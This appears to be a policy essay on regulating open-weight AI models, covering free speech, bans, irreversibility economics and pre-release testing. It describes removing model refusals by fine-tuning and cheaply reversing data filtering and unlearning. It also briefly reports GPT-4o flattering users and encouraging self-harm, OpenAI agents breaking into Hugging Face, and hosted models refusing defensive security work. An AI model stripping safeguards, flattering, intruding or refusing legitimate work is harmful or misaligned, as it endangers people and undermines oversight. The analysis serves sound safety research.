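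Weights have a weaker claim to protection than Snuffle in one respect. Programmers read source code and learn from it, while nobody can read billions of numbers and understand what they express. On this view, publishing weights is closer to handing over a machine than to explaining how it works. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Another Lawfare article argues instead that language models are made from expression and are models of it, so courts should treat them as pure speech. The government would then need a compelling reason for any restriction and would have to keep it narrow.

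The courts have not settled whether weights are speech, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections either way. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in 1965, when it ruled that a censor had to decide quickly, go to court promptly if it wanted to stop a film, and carry the burden of proof. A regulator could follow the same rules with weights, but it would have less time to test them.

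A ban after publication could be harder to defend than a license requirement before it, because a judge would ask what the ban could still achieve. In 1979 the US government got a court order stopping The Progressive magazine from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. A government trying to suppress a model already on thousands of computers would have to explain why its case was different. It could argue that a model is useful only to someone who runs it, so making the model harder to get still prevents harm, even though suppressing a widely known secret does not.

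### Would a ban work?

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. A ban could apply only to hosting sites, or also to cloud companies, to businesses that use the model, or to everyone. It would also have to define what counts as the model. If it lists files by hash, it would not cover altered copies. If it covers everything derived from the original, a company may not know that its own product is illegal. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* raises such cases against proposals to ban Chinese models: an American company that runs one on local servers, a version that an American startup has improved, and a derivative that somebody hosts in Europe.

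MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but wants one for models that fail a safety assessment. Otherwise, he argues, failing would have no consequences. He expects a ban to push dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies would find them as unattractive as stolen credit cards. He quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng for the opposing view that a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the weights.

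MacCarthy replies that people say the same about gun control, and that governments still ban guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images. The comparison with guns doesn't help him much, because a government can collect guns and control the factories that make more. The other two are better comparisons because they also involve files. Copyright law has made piracy less convenient but hasn't eliminated it, and prosecutions haven't removed all abuse images from circulation.

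He also claims that bad actors would have to get a banned model from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run it on servers from a company such as Amazon, both of which are subject to US law. This is wrong for small models, which people can share by BitTorrent and run at home. It is closer to true for the largest models, because a criminal would probably have to rent computers to run one, and a cloud company that obeyed the ban could refuse service if it knew what the criminal was running.

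Peng's objection also doesn't weigh the harm a ban prevents against what legitimate users lose. Suppose a model has 100,000 users in a country, of whom 20 want to do serious harm, and a ban stops 99 percent of the legitimate users but only half of the malicious ones. The ban then stops about 99,000 legitimate users and ten malicious ones. It is still worth having if those ten would on average have done more than 9,900 times as much harm as each legitimate user loses. This is unlikely for a model that helps with petty fraud but quite plausible for one that could help start an epidemic, particularly if the legitimate users can switch to another model that does almost the same work.

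Users of a banned model can't always switch easily to another. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to analyze the attack because hosted models had refused the work, according to the Atlantic Council. A ban on models that can assist with hacking could deprive defenders of a tool while some attackers keep theirs. The Atlantic Council also cites a survey in which nearly half of the responding startup founders used open-weight models in their products. Those companies would lose more from a ban on all Chinese open models than from the ban MacCarthy proposes, which would cover only a model that had failed a test.

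He accepts that foreign hosts and users remain out of reach, and he proposes cooperating with China. The US and China already work together against child abuse networks and online fraud. He also suggests making access to the US market conditional on safety tests for every model, open or closed. This might persuade companies that want American customers, but a developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing in the US has less reason to comply.

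Enough of these measures could remove a dangerous model from app stores, major clouds and the products of law-abiding companies, and far fewer people would then use it. The remaining copies would still work, so hosts would have to keep blocking new uploads and prosecutors would have to keep bringing cases for as long as the model could do harm.

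## How irreversibility changes the standard for release

Working copies of a published model remain after takedowns and prosecutions, so most of the protection against harm has to come from the decision whether to publish. Economists have studied irreversible decisions since the 1970s, first for forests and later for drugs, company mergers and AI. They have worked out how much stronger the evidence of safety should be when a decision can't be undone, which depends heavily on what people could learn by waiting.

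### Option value

Suppose a government is deciding whether to build a road through a forest. Building now would permanently destroy the forest, but if the government waits a few years, it may learn how valuable the forest is, and it can still build the road. The value of being able to choose later, with better information, is called option value. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did Henry in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

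Suppose the road will be worth 4 in the later years, and the forest will be worth either 10 or nothing, with equal probability. A planner who will never learn which it is compares 4 with the forest's average of 5 and keeps the forest. A planner who will find out before deciding keeps the forest if it is worth 10 and otherwise builds the road, for an average of 7. The option value is the difference between 7 and 5, which is 2. It also raises the extra benefit the road must bring in the early years to justify building now, from more than 1 for the first planner to more than 3 for the second.

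*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) gives a short proof that option value is never negative. On average, choosing after the uncertainty is resolved turns out at least as well as choosing beforehand based on expected values. The result doesn't depend on risk aversion. Henry proved that even planners who care only about average outcomes make too many irreversible decisions if they replace uncertain quantities with their expected values.

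An irreversible action can still be right. According to *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985), Arrow and Fisher held that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which the planner then weighs against the costs as usual. The option to postpone has value only if the planner learns something in the meantime.

### Approving a product in order to learn about it

In the forest example, the planner learns by waiting. With a new drug, much of the evidence comes from patients who take it. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) analyzes a regulator who learns a product's effects only by allowing it. If the effects are bad, the regulator can reverse the approval, but the company then has to pay to undo what it has done.

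They write θ for the product's net benefit to society in the first period, which is negative if the product does more harm than good. The regulator knows only how likely each value of θ is. If the product stays in use, it brings a further nθ in the second period, where n measures how long that period lasts compared with the first, after discounting. Undoing the approval costs the company k, which the regulator takes into account because the company's losses count as part of society's. Once the regulator knows θ, withdrawal is worthwhile only if the future loss exceeds k, which means that θ is below −k/n. The expected welfare from approval, W, is therefore

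W = E[θ] + n × (1 − G(−k/n)) × E[θ | θ ≥ −k/n] − k × G(−k/n)

Here E is the expected value, and G(−k/n) is the probability that θ is below −k/n, in which case the regulator withdraws the product. The first term is the expected result of the first period. The second covers the later period in the cases where the product stays, and the third is the cost of withdrawal in the cases where it doesn't.

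When k is small, W can be positive even if E[θ] is negative. The regulator may then approve a product that it expects to do harm on balance, because it can keep the product if it turns out well and remove it with little loss if it doesn't. As k rises, W falls. Once k is so large that the regulator wouldn't withdraw the product however bad it turned out to be, W equals (1 + n) × E[θ], and approval is right only if E[θ] is positive.

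For a drug, the cost of a recall, k, includes notifying pharmacies, destroying stock and moving patients to another treatment, and is usually moderate. No amount of money would recover every copy of published model weights, so a regulator has to treat k for weights as larger than any harm a recall could prevent.

### A worked release threshold

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) contains a simpler version in which AI is either harmful or harmless. This makes it easy to calculate a release threshold, the highest probability of serious harm at which release is still the better choice.

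An AI model brings a benefit b in each of two periods. With probability μ it is harmful, in which case it also does damage d in each period. The discount factor δ is the weight given to the second period. If b = 1, d = 10 and δ = 0.9, a harmless model brings a gain of 1 in the first period and 0.9 in the second, while a harmful one causes a net loss of 9 and then 8.1.

Suppose first that the developer can withdraw the model, and that a period of full use reveals for certain whether it is harmful. If it is, the developer withdraws it and the second period brings nothing. The expected payoff from release is

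b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

This is positive if μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), which is 1.9/10.9, or about 17 percent. (Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in its proof give a plus.) At a harm probability of 15 percent, release has an expected loss of 0.5 in the first period and an expected gain of 0.765 in the second, for a net expected gain of 0.265.

Now suppose that nobody can withdraw the model, that the only choice is between full release and none, and that waiting teaches nothing. A harmful model keeps doing damage in the second period, and the expected payoff is

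(1 + δ)(b − μd)

The threshold falls to b/d, or 10 percent. At 15 percent, the release that was worth 0.265 has an expected loss of 0.95. Use still reveals the harm, but nobody can act on that information, so it has no value for this decision.

In the third case the release is also irreversible, but the developer can start small. It releases the model to a fraction x of users, and if the model is harmful, this reveals it with probability x. The developer can expand the release later but can't shrink it. If no harm appears, it goes on to full release. The expected payoff is

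(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x)

The first part is the value of the two stages without learning, and the second is the gain from learning. With probability μx, the model is harmful and the developer finds out, which spares each user in the remaining fraction, 1 − x, a second-period loss of δ(d − b). This gain is largest when x is one half, because a very small release is unlikely to reveal the harm and a nearly complete one leaves few users to protect.

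Full release is best only if the payoff is still rising when x reaches 1. The slope there is b − μd − δμ(d − b), which is positive if μ is below b/((1 + δ)d − δb). That is 1/18.1, or about 5.5 percent. At 8 percent, full release is worth 0.38 and may look like a good decision, but releasing the model to about 65 percent of users is worth 0.46. Partial release remains worthwhile up to about 11.8 percent, and beyond that the developer should release nothing. (Gans's draft puts this upper limit at what would be about 14 percent here, but even the best partial release has a negative payoff at that probability.)

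A developer can't limit a public download to 65 percent of users, because anyone who has the file can pass it on. Published weights therefore belong to the second case unless the developer first learns something by other means, such as laboratory tests or a hosted trial.

Some releases fall between the reversible and irreversible cases. If a release can be withdrawn at a loss of k, the first threshold becomes (1 + δ)b/(d + δb + k). This threshold falls from 17 percent when k is zero to about 13 percent when k is 4. It reaches 10 percent when k is 8.1, where the loss from withdrawal equals the most it could save.

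A takedown may also prevent only part of the later harm. If the harm is proportional to use and a takedown ends 90 percent of that use at little cost, the threshold is about 16 percent, almost as high as with a full recall. But in the earlier example of five would-be attackers, each has an even chance of finding no copy after a takedown. The takedown therefore reduces the chance of an attack by only about 3 percent, and the threshold barely exceeds 10 percent. The option of a takedown can justify a more lenient decision about a model that mainly helps with petty fraud, but not about one that could help a single person start an epidemic.

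The reversible threshold also depends on how quickly harm is detected. With δ = 0.9, the two periods count about equally. If harm became obvious within the first tenth of a model's useful life, the second period would count about nine times as much as the first. The reversible threshold would then be 53 percent, while the all-or-nothing irreversible threshold would still be 10 percent. If harm surfaced only near the end, so that the second period counted a tenth as much as the first, the reversible threshold would be 11 percent. Vioxx was closer to this late-detection case, since it was on sale for more than five years before Merck withdrew it.

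### Separate standards for approval and withdrawal

In practice, evidence arrives gradually, and a regulator can keep testing before it decides. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a regulator that keeps updating the probability that a product is good. Each test before approval costs money. After approval, evidence comes from use, possibly at a different rate, and the product brings gains if it is good and losses if it is bad.

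The best policy sets three cut-offs for the probability that a product is good. The regulator approves the product once the probability reaches the upper cut-off, abandons it if the probability falls to the lower one, and keeps testing in between. It withdraws a product already on the market if the probability falls to a third cut-off, which lies between the other two.

Suppose the approval cut-off is 85 percent and the withdrawal cut-off is 60 percent. A drug whose probability of being good has dropped to 70 percent should stay on sale, even though the regulator wouldn't approve it today. The cut-offs differ because the two decisions have different consequences. A regulator that holds back a new drug can run more tests before exposing anyone to it. Withdrawing a drug, which Henry and colleagues treat as final, ends both its benefits and the flow of evidence from its use.

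If withdrawal is impossible, only the approval and rejection cut-offs remain. This is the problem the statistician Abraham Wald studied in 1945, in which an investigator gathers evidence until it is strong enough for a single final decision. The approval cut-off rises because a mistaken approval now brings losses for as long as the product is in use. In the earlier example, where the payoff is a gain of 1 or a loss of 9, an irreversible approval breaks even when the product is 90 percent likely to be good. If more tests are cheap, the regulator should keep testing even after the probability passes 90 percent. If it could withdraw the product later, it might reasonably approve at 85 percent.

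Published weights can't be withdrawn, so the case for publishing them has to be complete beforehand. Evidence gathered after release can still help defenders prepare and can inform decisions about later models.

Henry and colleagues also find that regulators should be lenient when a product brings large benefits that its maker can't charge for, because companies would otherwise do too little of the costly testing needed to bring such products to market. Supporters of open-weight models could cite this result, since most of the models' benefits go to people who pay nothing. But Henry and colleagues assume that the regulator can order a withdrawal, so the result may not apply to published weights.

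### Does waiting teach anything?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for delay. They model an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some of the industries that switched will be unable to go back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one, so the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

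In their numerical example, the initial probability of disaster is 20 percent. A disaster, if one is coming, arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the industries that have switched to the new technology then cannot switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent. The faster-growing technology should spread more slowly, partly because a disaster does more damage when the technology is more capable.

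These delays are long partly because learning is slow. Under the same assumptions, 20 years without a disaster would only reduce the probability from 20 percent to about 8 percent.

The learning also doesn't depend on use, so the disaster would come to light on the same schedule even if no industry had adopted the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and objects that many harms of AI may appear only once people use it. If so, a regulator who waits loses the benefits in the meantime and then faces the same decision with the same evidence.

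We can compare the two views by adding one number to the earlier example. Let λ be the probability that a harmful model is found out during a one-period delay, before anyone has used it. Immediate, irreversible release is still worth (1 + δ)(b − μd). Waiting, and then releasing the model only if no harm has come to light, is worth

δ(b − μd) + δμλ(d − b)

Immediate release is better if μ is below b/(d + δλ(d − b)). This threshold is 10 percent if waiting reveals nothing (λ = 0), 7.1 percent if waiting would expose a harmful model half the time (λ = 0.5), and 5.5 percent if it would always expose one (λ = 1).

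At a harm probability of 8 percent, delay is worthwhile if it would have at least a 31 percent chance of exposing a harmful model. If the chance is lower, the regulator should release the model now, because at 8 percent releasing it is better than never releasing it. The case for delay therefore depends on how much the delay would reveal, not on irreversibility alone.

Testing can also make a release acceptable. If a model has a 15 percent chance of being harmful, publishing its weights immediately is a mistake. But if a period of testing would catch a harmful model at least 37 percent of the time, and the tests find nothing, publication becomes worthwhile. This calculation assumes that the tests' only drawback is delay and that they never raise a false alarm.

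Environmental economists had a similar dispute in the 1980s. A. Myrick Freeman pointed out that developing a site is sometimes the only way to learn about it, which strengthens the case for some development. Fisher and Hanemann agreed in principle and gave the example of exploratory drilling for oil off the California coast. But they thought uncertainty about environmental damage could usually be reduced in another way, such as biological research on the plants at risk, which doesn't require development. Whether learning about a harm requires going ahead is a question of fact, and the answer can differ for each kind of harm.

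As with drugs, testing an AI model before release reveals some risks better than others. Testers can ask a model for help with a biological weapon before anyone else has access to it, so delaying release can teach them a great deal about that danger. They are much less likely to predict how millions of people will change their behavior in response to the model. Gans gives the example of schools, where AI might discourage students by making assessment harder but also give them new ways to learn. Tests would probably show the direct effects but not how teachers and students adapt over several years.

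Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption may help people learn or may increase the risk, and they leave both possibilities for later research. But Gans's argument is weaker for published weights than for AI in general, because he assumes that wider use makes harm easier to detect. A developer that has published its weights can't see how people use the copies, so it may learn less from a million downloads than from a much smaller hosted service whose requests it can examine.

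A delay also produces no new evidence unless somebody does the research, and companies may have little reason to. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) analyzes a company that can spend its limited resources either on developing a product or on looking for harm. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, and fines companies once harm is proven, the company gains nothing by looking. One way to change this is to let the regulator ban a product without proof of harm, so that the company needs evidence to stay on the market. Similarly, a rule that postponed the publication of model weights until developers had produced specified evidence would give them a reason to do the research, whereas a fixed six-month delay would not.

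### What the thresholds leave out

The probabilities that go into these formulas are mostly guesses. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20 percent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI researchers, to allow for lesser misuses, and they acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the numbers that determine the best policy. Two competent experts could easily give estimates as far apart as 4 and 20 percent. In the worked example, a regulator with the lower estimate should publish immediately under any of the rules, while one with the higher estimate should refuse unless further tests can change its mind.

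The damage is just as uncertain. This table shows the thresholds for different amounts of damage, with the benefit still 1 per period and the discount factor 0.9:

| Damage per period if harmful | Release can be withdrawn | Irreversible, nothing to learn first | Irreversible, a partial release can reveal harm first (limit for full release) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 20% | 12% |
| 10 | 17% | 10% | 5.5% |
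| 100 | 1.9% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.19% | 0.1% | 0.05% |

The thresholds vary greatly from row to row, but they fall in the same order in every row, and the reversible threshold is roughly two to four times the irreversible ones. The comparison between them is therefore more reliable than any single figure. A regulator who would accept a certain risk from a hosted model should demand a lower risk before its weights are published, even if nobody can say exactly where either limit lies.

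The threshold in the last row is hard to verify because ordinary testing can rarely show that a probability is below 0.1 percent. By the rule of three, a drug trial would need about 3,000 patients with no cases, and no one can run 3,000 independent trials of whether a model will help to cause a catastrophe. As the possible damage grows, the threshold approaches zero. If the possible loss is unlimited, as some people believe human extinction would be, the standard would rule out any release with any chance of causing it, along with many other human activities.

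Economists sometimes avoid this result by limiting how good or bad an outcome can be. Acemoglu and Lensman cite work by Charles Jones on AI that raises economic growth but might cause human extinction. Whether such AI is worth using depends crucially on how much people dislike risk and whether the value they get from consumption has a ceiling. Data about AI can't settle either question. Recall also does little to solve the problem of extreme damage, because the calculation for reversible releases includes a full period of harm before anyone acts, and some harms, such as an epidemic, continue after the model is switched off.

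Benefits can be lasting too. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, notes that the costs of a policy may be as irreversible as the damage it prevents. If a regulator delays a model that would have helped find a treatment, releasing it later won't save the patients who died in the meantime. Those lost benefits are part of b, but they are easy to underestimate because nobody can identify the people who would have gained.

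Publishing the weights also protects users from losing a model that works well. A company may close a hosted service because it is unprofitable, even if the model is harmless. If the chance of this is 20 percent, then in the example with a damage of 10, publishing the weights is better than hosting the model only if the probability of harm is below about 2 percent. Permanence therefore makes up for the loss of recall only when a model is very likely to be safe.

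*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the preference for keeping options open holds in more situations than economists had generally recognized. But it can fail when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period in return for more in another.

A company may be able to choose how hard its product is to withdraw. Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that a company facing later review will make its product more costly to undo than is best for society, because a high cost discourages the regulator from acting. Their example is Facebook, which began integrating WhatsApp with its own platform, making the two companies more expensive to separate.

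A company whose hosted model is under investigation could put it beyond the regulator's reach in an afternoon by publishing the weights. Most companies that sell access to their models would probably not want to do this, because they would be giving away their main product. A company that earns its money from advertising or chips would lose less.

The company would also have less reason to behave well afterwards, because a regulator can't threaten to withdraw a model that has already spread. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that Facebook limited the forwarding of WhatsApp messages partly to win goodwill with policymakers, who might otherwise act against it.

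In their analysis, if the regulator could commit to reversing its approval whenever the company raised the cost of reversal, the company would have no reason to raise it. They doubt this would usually work, because it is hard to specify in advance how reversible a merger should be. Publishing weights is easier to define and notice, but a threat to reverse the approval would be useless once the file was public. A regulator would therefore have to require separate approval for publication, even for a model it had already allowed the company to host.

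## What has to be tested before weights are published

A separate approval for publishing weights would need its own tests, because people can change a model after they download it. A drug regulator judges a tablet in the form patients will take. Someone assessing an open-weight model has to judge both the published file and whatever a capable stranger could turn it into at any time while copies exist.

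### Judging a model that others can alter

A company that hosts a model can rely on protections outside the weights. It can filter questions and answers, have staff look for misuse, and close the accounts of people who break its rules. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer can publish filters along with the weights, but that anyone who has the model can easily switch them off. After publication, the developer also can't monitor how people use the model or close their accounts.

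Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published that August. The researchers report that this model now has more than three million downloads a month.

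The only safeguards in a published weights file are the model's refusals and the gaps in its knowledge. Developers have often tested the refusals by counting how many dangerous requests the model turns down. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this measures only the released version. On a set of long written questions about biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained it further, it scored above their estimate of about 20 percent for human experts. An assessor who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model knew nothing dangerous.

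Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only make removing safeguards expensive. An assessor therefore needs to know what an altered model could do and how much it would cost to make.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They covered biology and cybersecurity, two of the three areas OpenAI tracks because its models might cause severe harm there. They left out the third, AI that improves itself, because they thought gpt-oss was far from dangerous in that area and that a little extra training would not change this.

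OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using the company's best training methods. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, and it remained about as capable as before. They also trained it to solve biology problems with a web browser and, for cybersecurity, to solve hacking puzzles. OpenAI did not publish the altered models.

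The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss models with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the level it calls High. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. If the altered models could do no more than o3, they would presumably be below High too.

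The extra training helped a great deal in biology, partly because the model no longer refused. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. On four more tests, which the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio helped run, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a web browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

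In cybersecurity, the training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused a hacking task, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures had little to do with hacking. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up too early.

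OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these results and concluded that the altered model had not reached High in either area. OpenAI also asked whether publication would significantly advance the biology capabilities of open-weight models, and found that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most tests. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to publish. They call the added risk small but warn that the measurements are noisy.

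This was a much harder test than counting refusals, and few real attackers could match OpenAI's staff and equipment. But the conclusion depends heavily on OpenAI's earlier judgment of o3, so any mistake there would carry over to gpt-oss. The training sets were also fairly small, and the researchers did not add back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A patient attacker might do better with larger training sets or with those documents. Even so, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

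### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

The developers of the polio vaccine nOPV2 altered the virus itself, because nobody can supervise a virus once it is spreading. The nearest equivalent for a model is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the weights contain no hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover. Developers can also try "unlearning", in which they train a finished model to forget a topic, but attackers can usually reverse this within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights.)

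In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. One learned from all the available text, and the others from text without material related to biological weapons. The filter searched for terms such as "pathogen" and removed any document containing at least two terms from its list, about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small AI classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final stage and cleared nearly half of them. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

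The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but much worse on questions about the removed topics. When the filtered models had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on scientific papers about those topics. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (fragments of text), more than ten times as much as models protected only after training could resist. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous topics, but it brought back none of the knowledge that the filter had kept out. Many businesses fine-tune models for ordinary work and could remove a safeguard without meaning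 to.

Filtering a model's training data does not stop it from using information that a user supplies. The filtered models did well on questions about dangerous biology when they were given a summary of a paper that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but fine-tuning the model and then supplying the text defeated every defense the researchers tried. Filtering also seems to suppress knowledge better than behavior. A model needs rare facts to help with a virus but not to be abusive, so filtering out toxic text does not reliably stop a model from producing it.

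Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning also cost very little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the cost of one such attack on a *Deep Ignorance* model at about $50 in rented computing, and they treat the attack as enough to recover the lost knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands. They think the main obstacle may be finding good text to train on. The papers and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make and were fairly harmless. Dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

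A weak filter may have no effect. For gpt-oss, OpenAI removed hazardous documents and also cut several collections of biology text roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without that cut, and found no substantial difference in biology. A model can still learn a fact from the half that remains. O'Brien and colleagues instead designed their filter to remove nearly everything on its topic, even if that meant losing many harmless documents.

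### Tests of durability in 2026

Later experiments confirm that filtering outlasts unlearning, but their results differ on what happens as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) attacked models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Their best filter removed individual tokens, and undoing it in the largest model took 13 times as much text as undoing a leading unlearning method. Undoing a filter that removed whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues' did, took only 1.5 times as much text as undoing the unlearning. Larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, relative to their original training.

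Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text. They left viral proteins out of the training data, which made the larger models worse at predicting how mutations affect viruses. They then fine-tuned the models on the removed proteins. Larger models needed more fine-tuning to recover, even as a share of the original training. Under their cost assumptions, recovery cost about $15 for a model with 650 million weights and $47 to $79 for one with 3 billion. An attacker could easily afford this, and most of the missing data is public. They conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to sensitive data.

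In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model with 1 billion weights on filtered data and, during training, repeatedly adjusted it to become worse at medical text. Raising it to the level of an unfiltered model then took more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the $50 attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models, that attack would cost about $1,000. Nobody has shown that it applies there, and the largest open-weight models are more than 100 times the size of any in these experiments.

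### Describing the attacker in advance

Whether $1,000 is an obstacle depends on the attacker. Zhang argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague, which makes their test results hard to interpret or compare. Zhang's taxonomy describes an attacker by technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has several levels, based on research into terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity.

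Developers would choose the levels before running any tests, much as medical researchers publish their plan for analyzing a trial before they see the results. They could not then quietly switch to a weaker attacker after an alarming score. Stating the levels also shows what a result does not cover. In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI specified its attacker's skill, data and money but gave no time limit. This gap is serious for an open-weight model because an attacker can keep trying for years.

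The taxonomy makes a release decision easier to check, but it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Zhang leaves that for later work.

### The framework of November 2026

Concordia AI and Z.AI (2026), in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, set out how a developer could turn a risk assessment into a release decision. Concordia AI is a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Z.AI develops the GLM series of open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. They sort models into three zones:

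| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the refusals or fine-tunes the model for harm | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of their effects |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with safeguards from the developer and hosting sites | Restrict or stage the release, for example by admitting vetted researchers or by hosting the model while evaluating publication |
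| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a line in an area such as biological threats or cyberattacks | Suspend or postpone the release and reassess |

The green zone requires that altered versions of the model be acceptable too. Most options in the yellow zone don't include publishing the weights. A developer can still move toward publication in stages, as Z.AI did with its own GLM-5.3 in 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, then more users got access to a hosted version, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

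Concordia AI and Z.AI acknowledge that if a model is found to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, the release cannot be reversed and only "ecosystem-level responses" remain. Hosting sites can block copies, researchers can track altered versions, and likely victims can improve their defenses. The red zone therefore prevents harm only if the developer classifies the model correctly before publishing its weights.

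To classify a model, assessors weigh where people will use it, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced attacker could make it do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Publishing the weights makes the first two harder to control, so an ability that would be acceptable in a hosted model may be too dangerous in an open-weight one. The framework recommends a "holistic judgment" rather than specifying how much lower the threshold should be, so two careful assessors could easily put the same model in different zones.

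Concordia AI and Z.AI describe four levels of attacker, from ordinary users to groups with resources comparable to a developer's. They also note a risk that someone profiling a single attacker might overlook: a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and share the result, so the $50 or $1,000 has to be paid only once.

Two parts of the framework are poorly suited to a decision that cannot be reversed. It takes into account society's resilience at the time of release, but copies of the weights will still work if that resilience later declines. It also leaves out the risk of people losing control of an AI system, on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows that publishing weights increases this risk. Concordia AI and Z.AI promise to add the risk if such evidence appears, but by then a revised framework could affect only later releases.

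### What tests before release cannot show

A model's abilities depend partly on the software around it, which can keep improving after the weights are fixed. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss only basic tools, but they cite earlier studies in which models did better with programs that tracked progress and divided the work among several helpers. Such programs might well fix some of the failures they saw in the hacking tests, like poor use of time. An attacker could also combine gpt-oss with other models, including ones that did not exist when OpenAI tested it. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning on a few examples and letting a model reason in repeated rounds have both raised scores well above what developers had advertised.

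Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA, gained abilities after release without anyone retraining it from scratch. Its developers had left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants. Maiwald and colleagues report that Black and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model on some of the missing genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities, meaning those useful for both research and harm. It isn't clear how much of the lost ability this restored, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. A developer could run this kind of attack before release, but it can't test a model with tools that don't exist yet.

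In February 2026 David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons that tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", as Zhang reports. By the rule of three, a drug trial without injuries puts an upper bound on the likely injury rate. Failed attacks on a model give no such bound, because a determined attacker will look for a method that the testers didn't try.

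Zhang also reports that after extensive tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that the model might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic released it anyway, but as a hosted service, so the company could still act if the model proved to be capable of this.

### Do developers hold open weights to a stricter standard?

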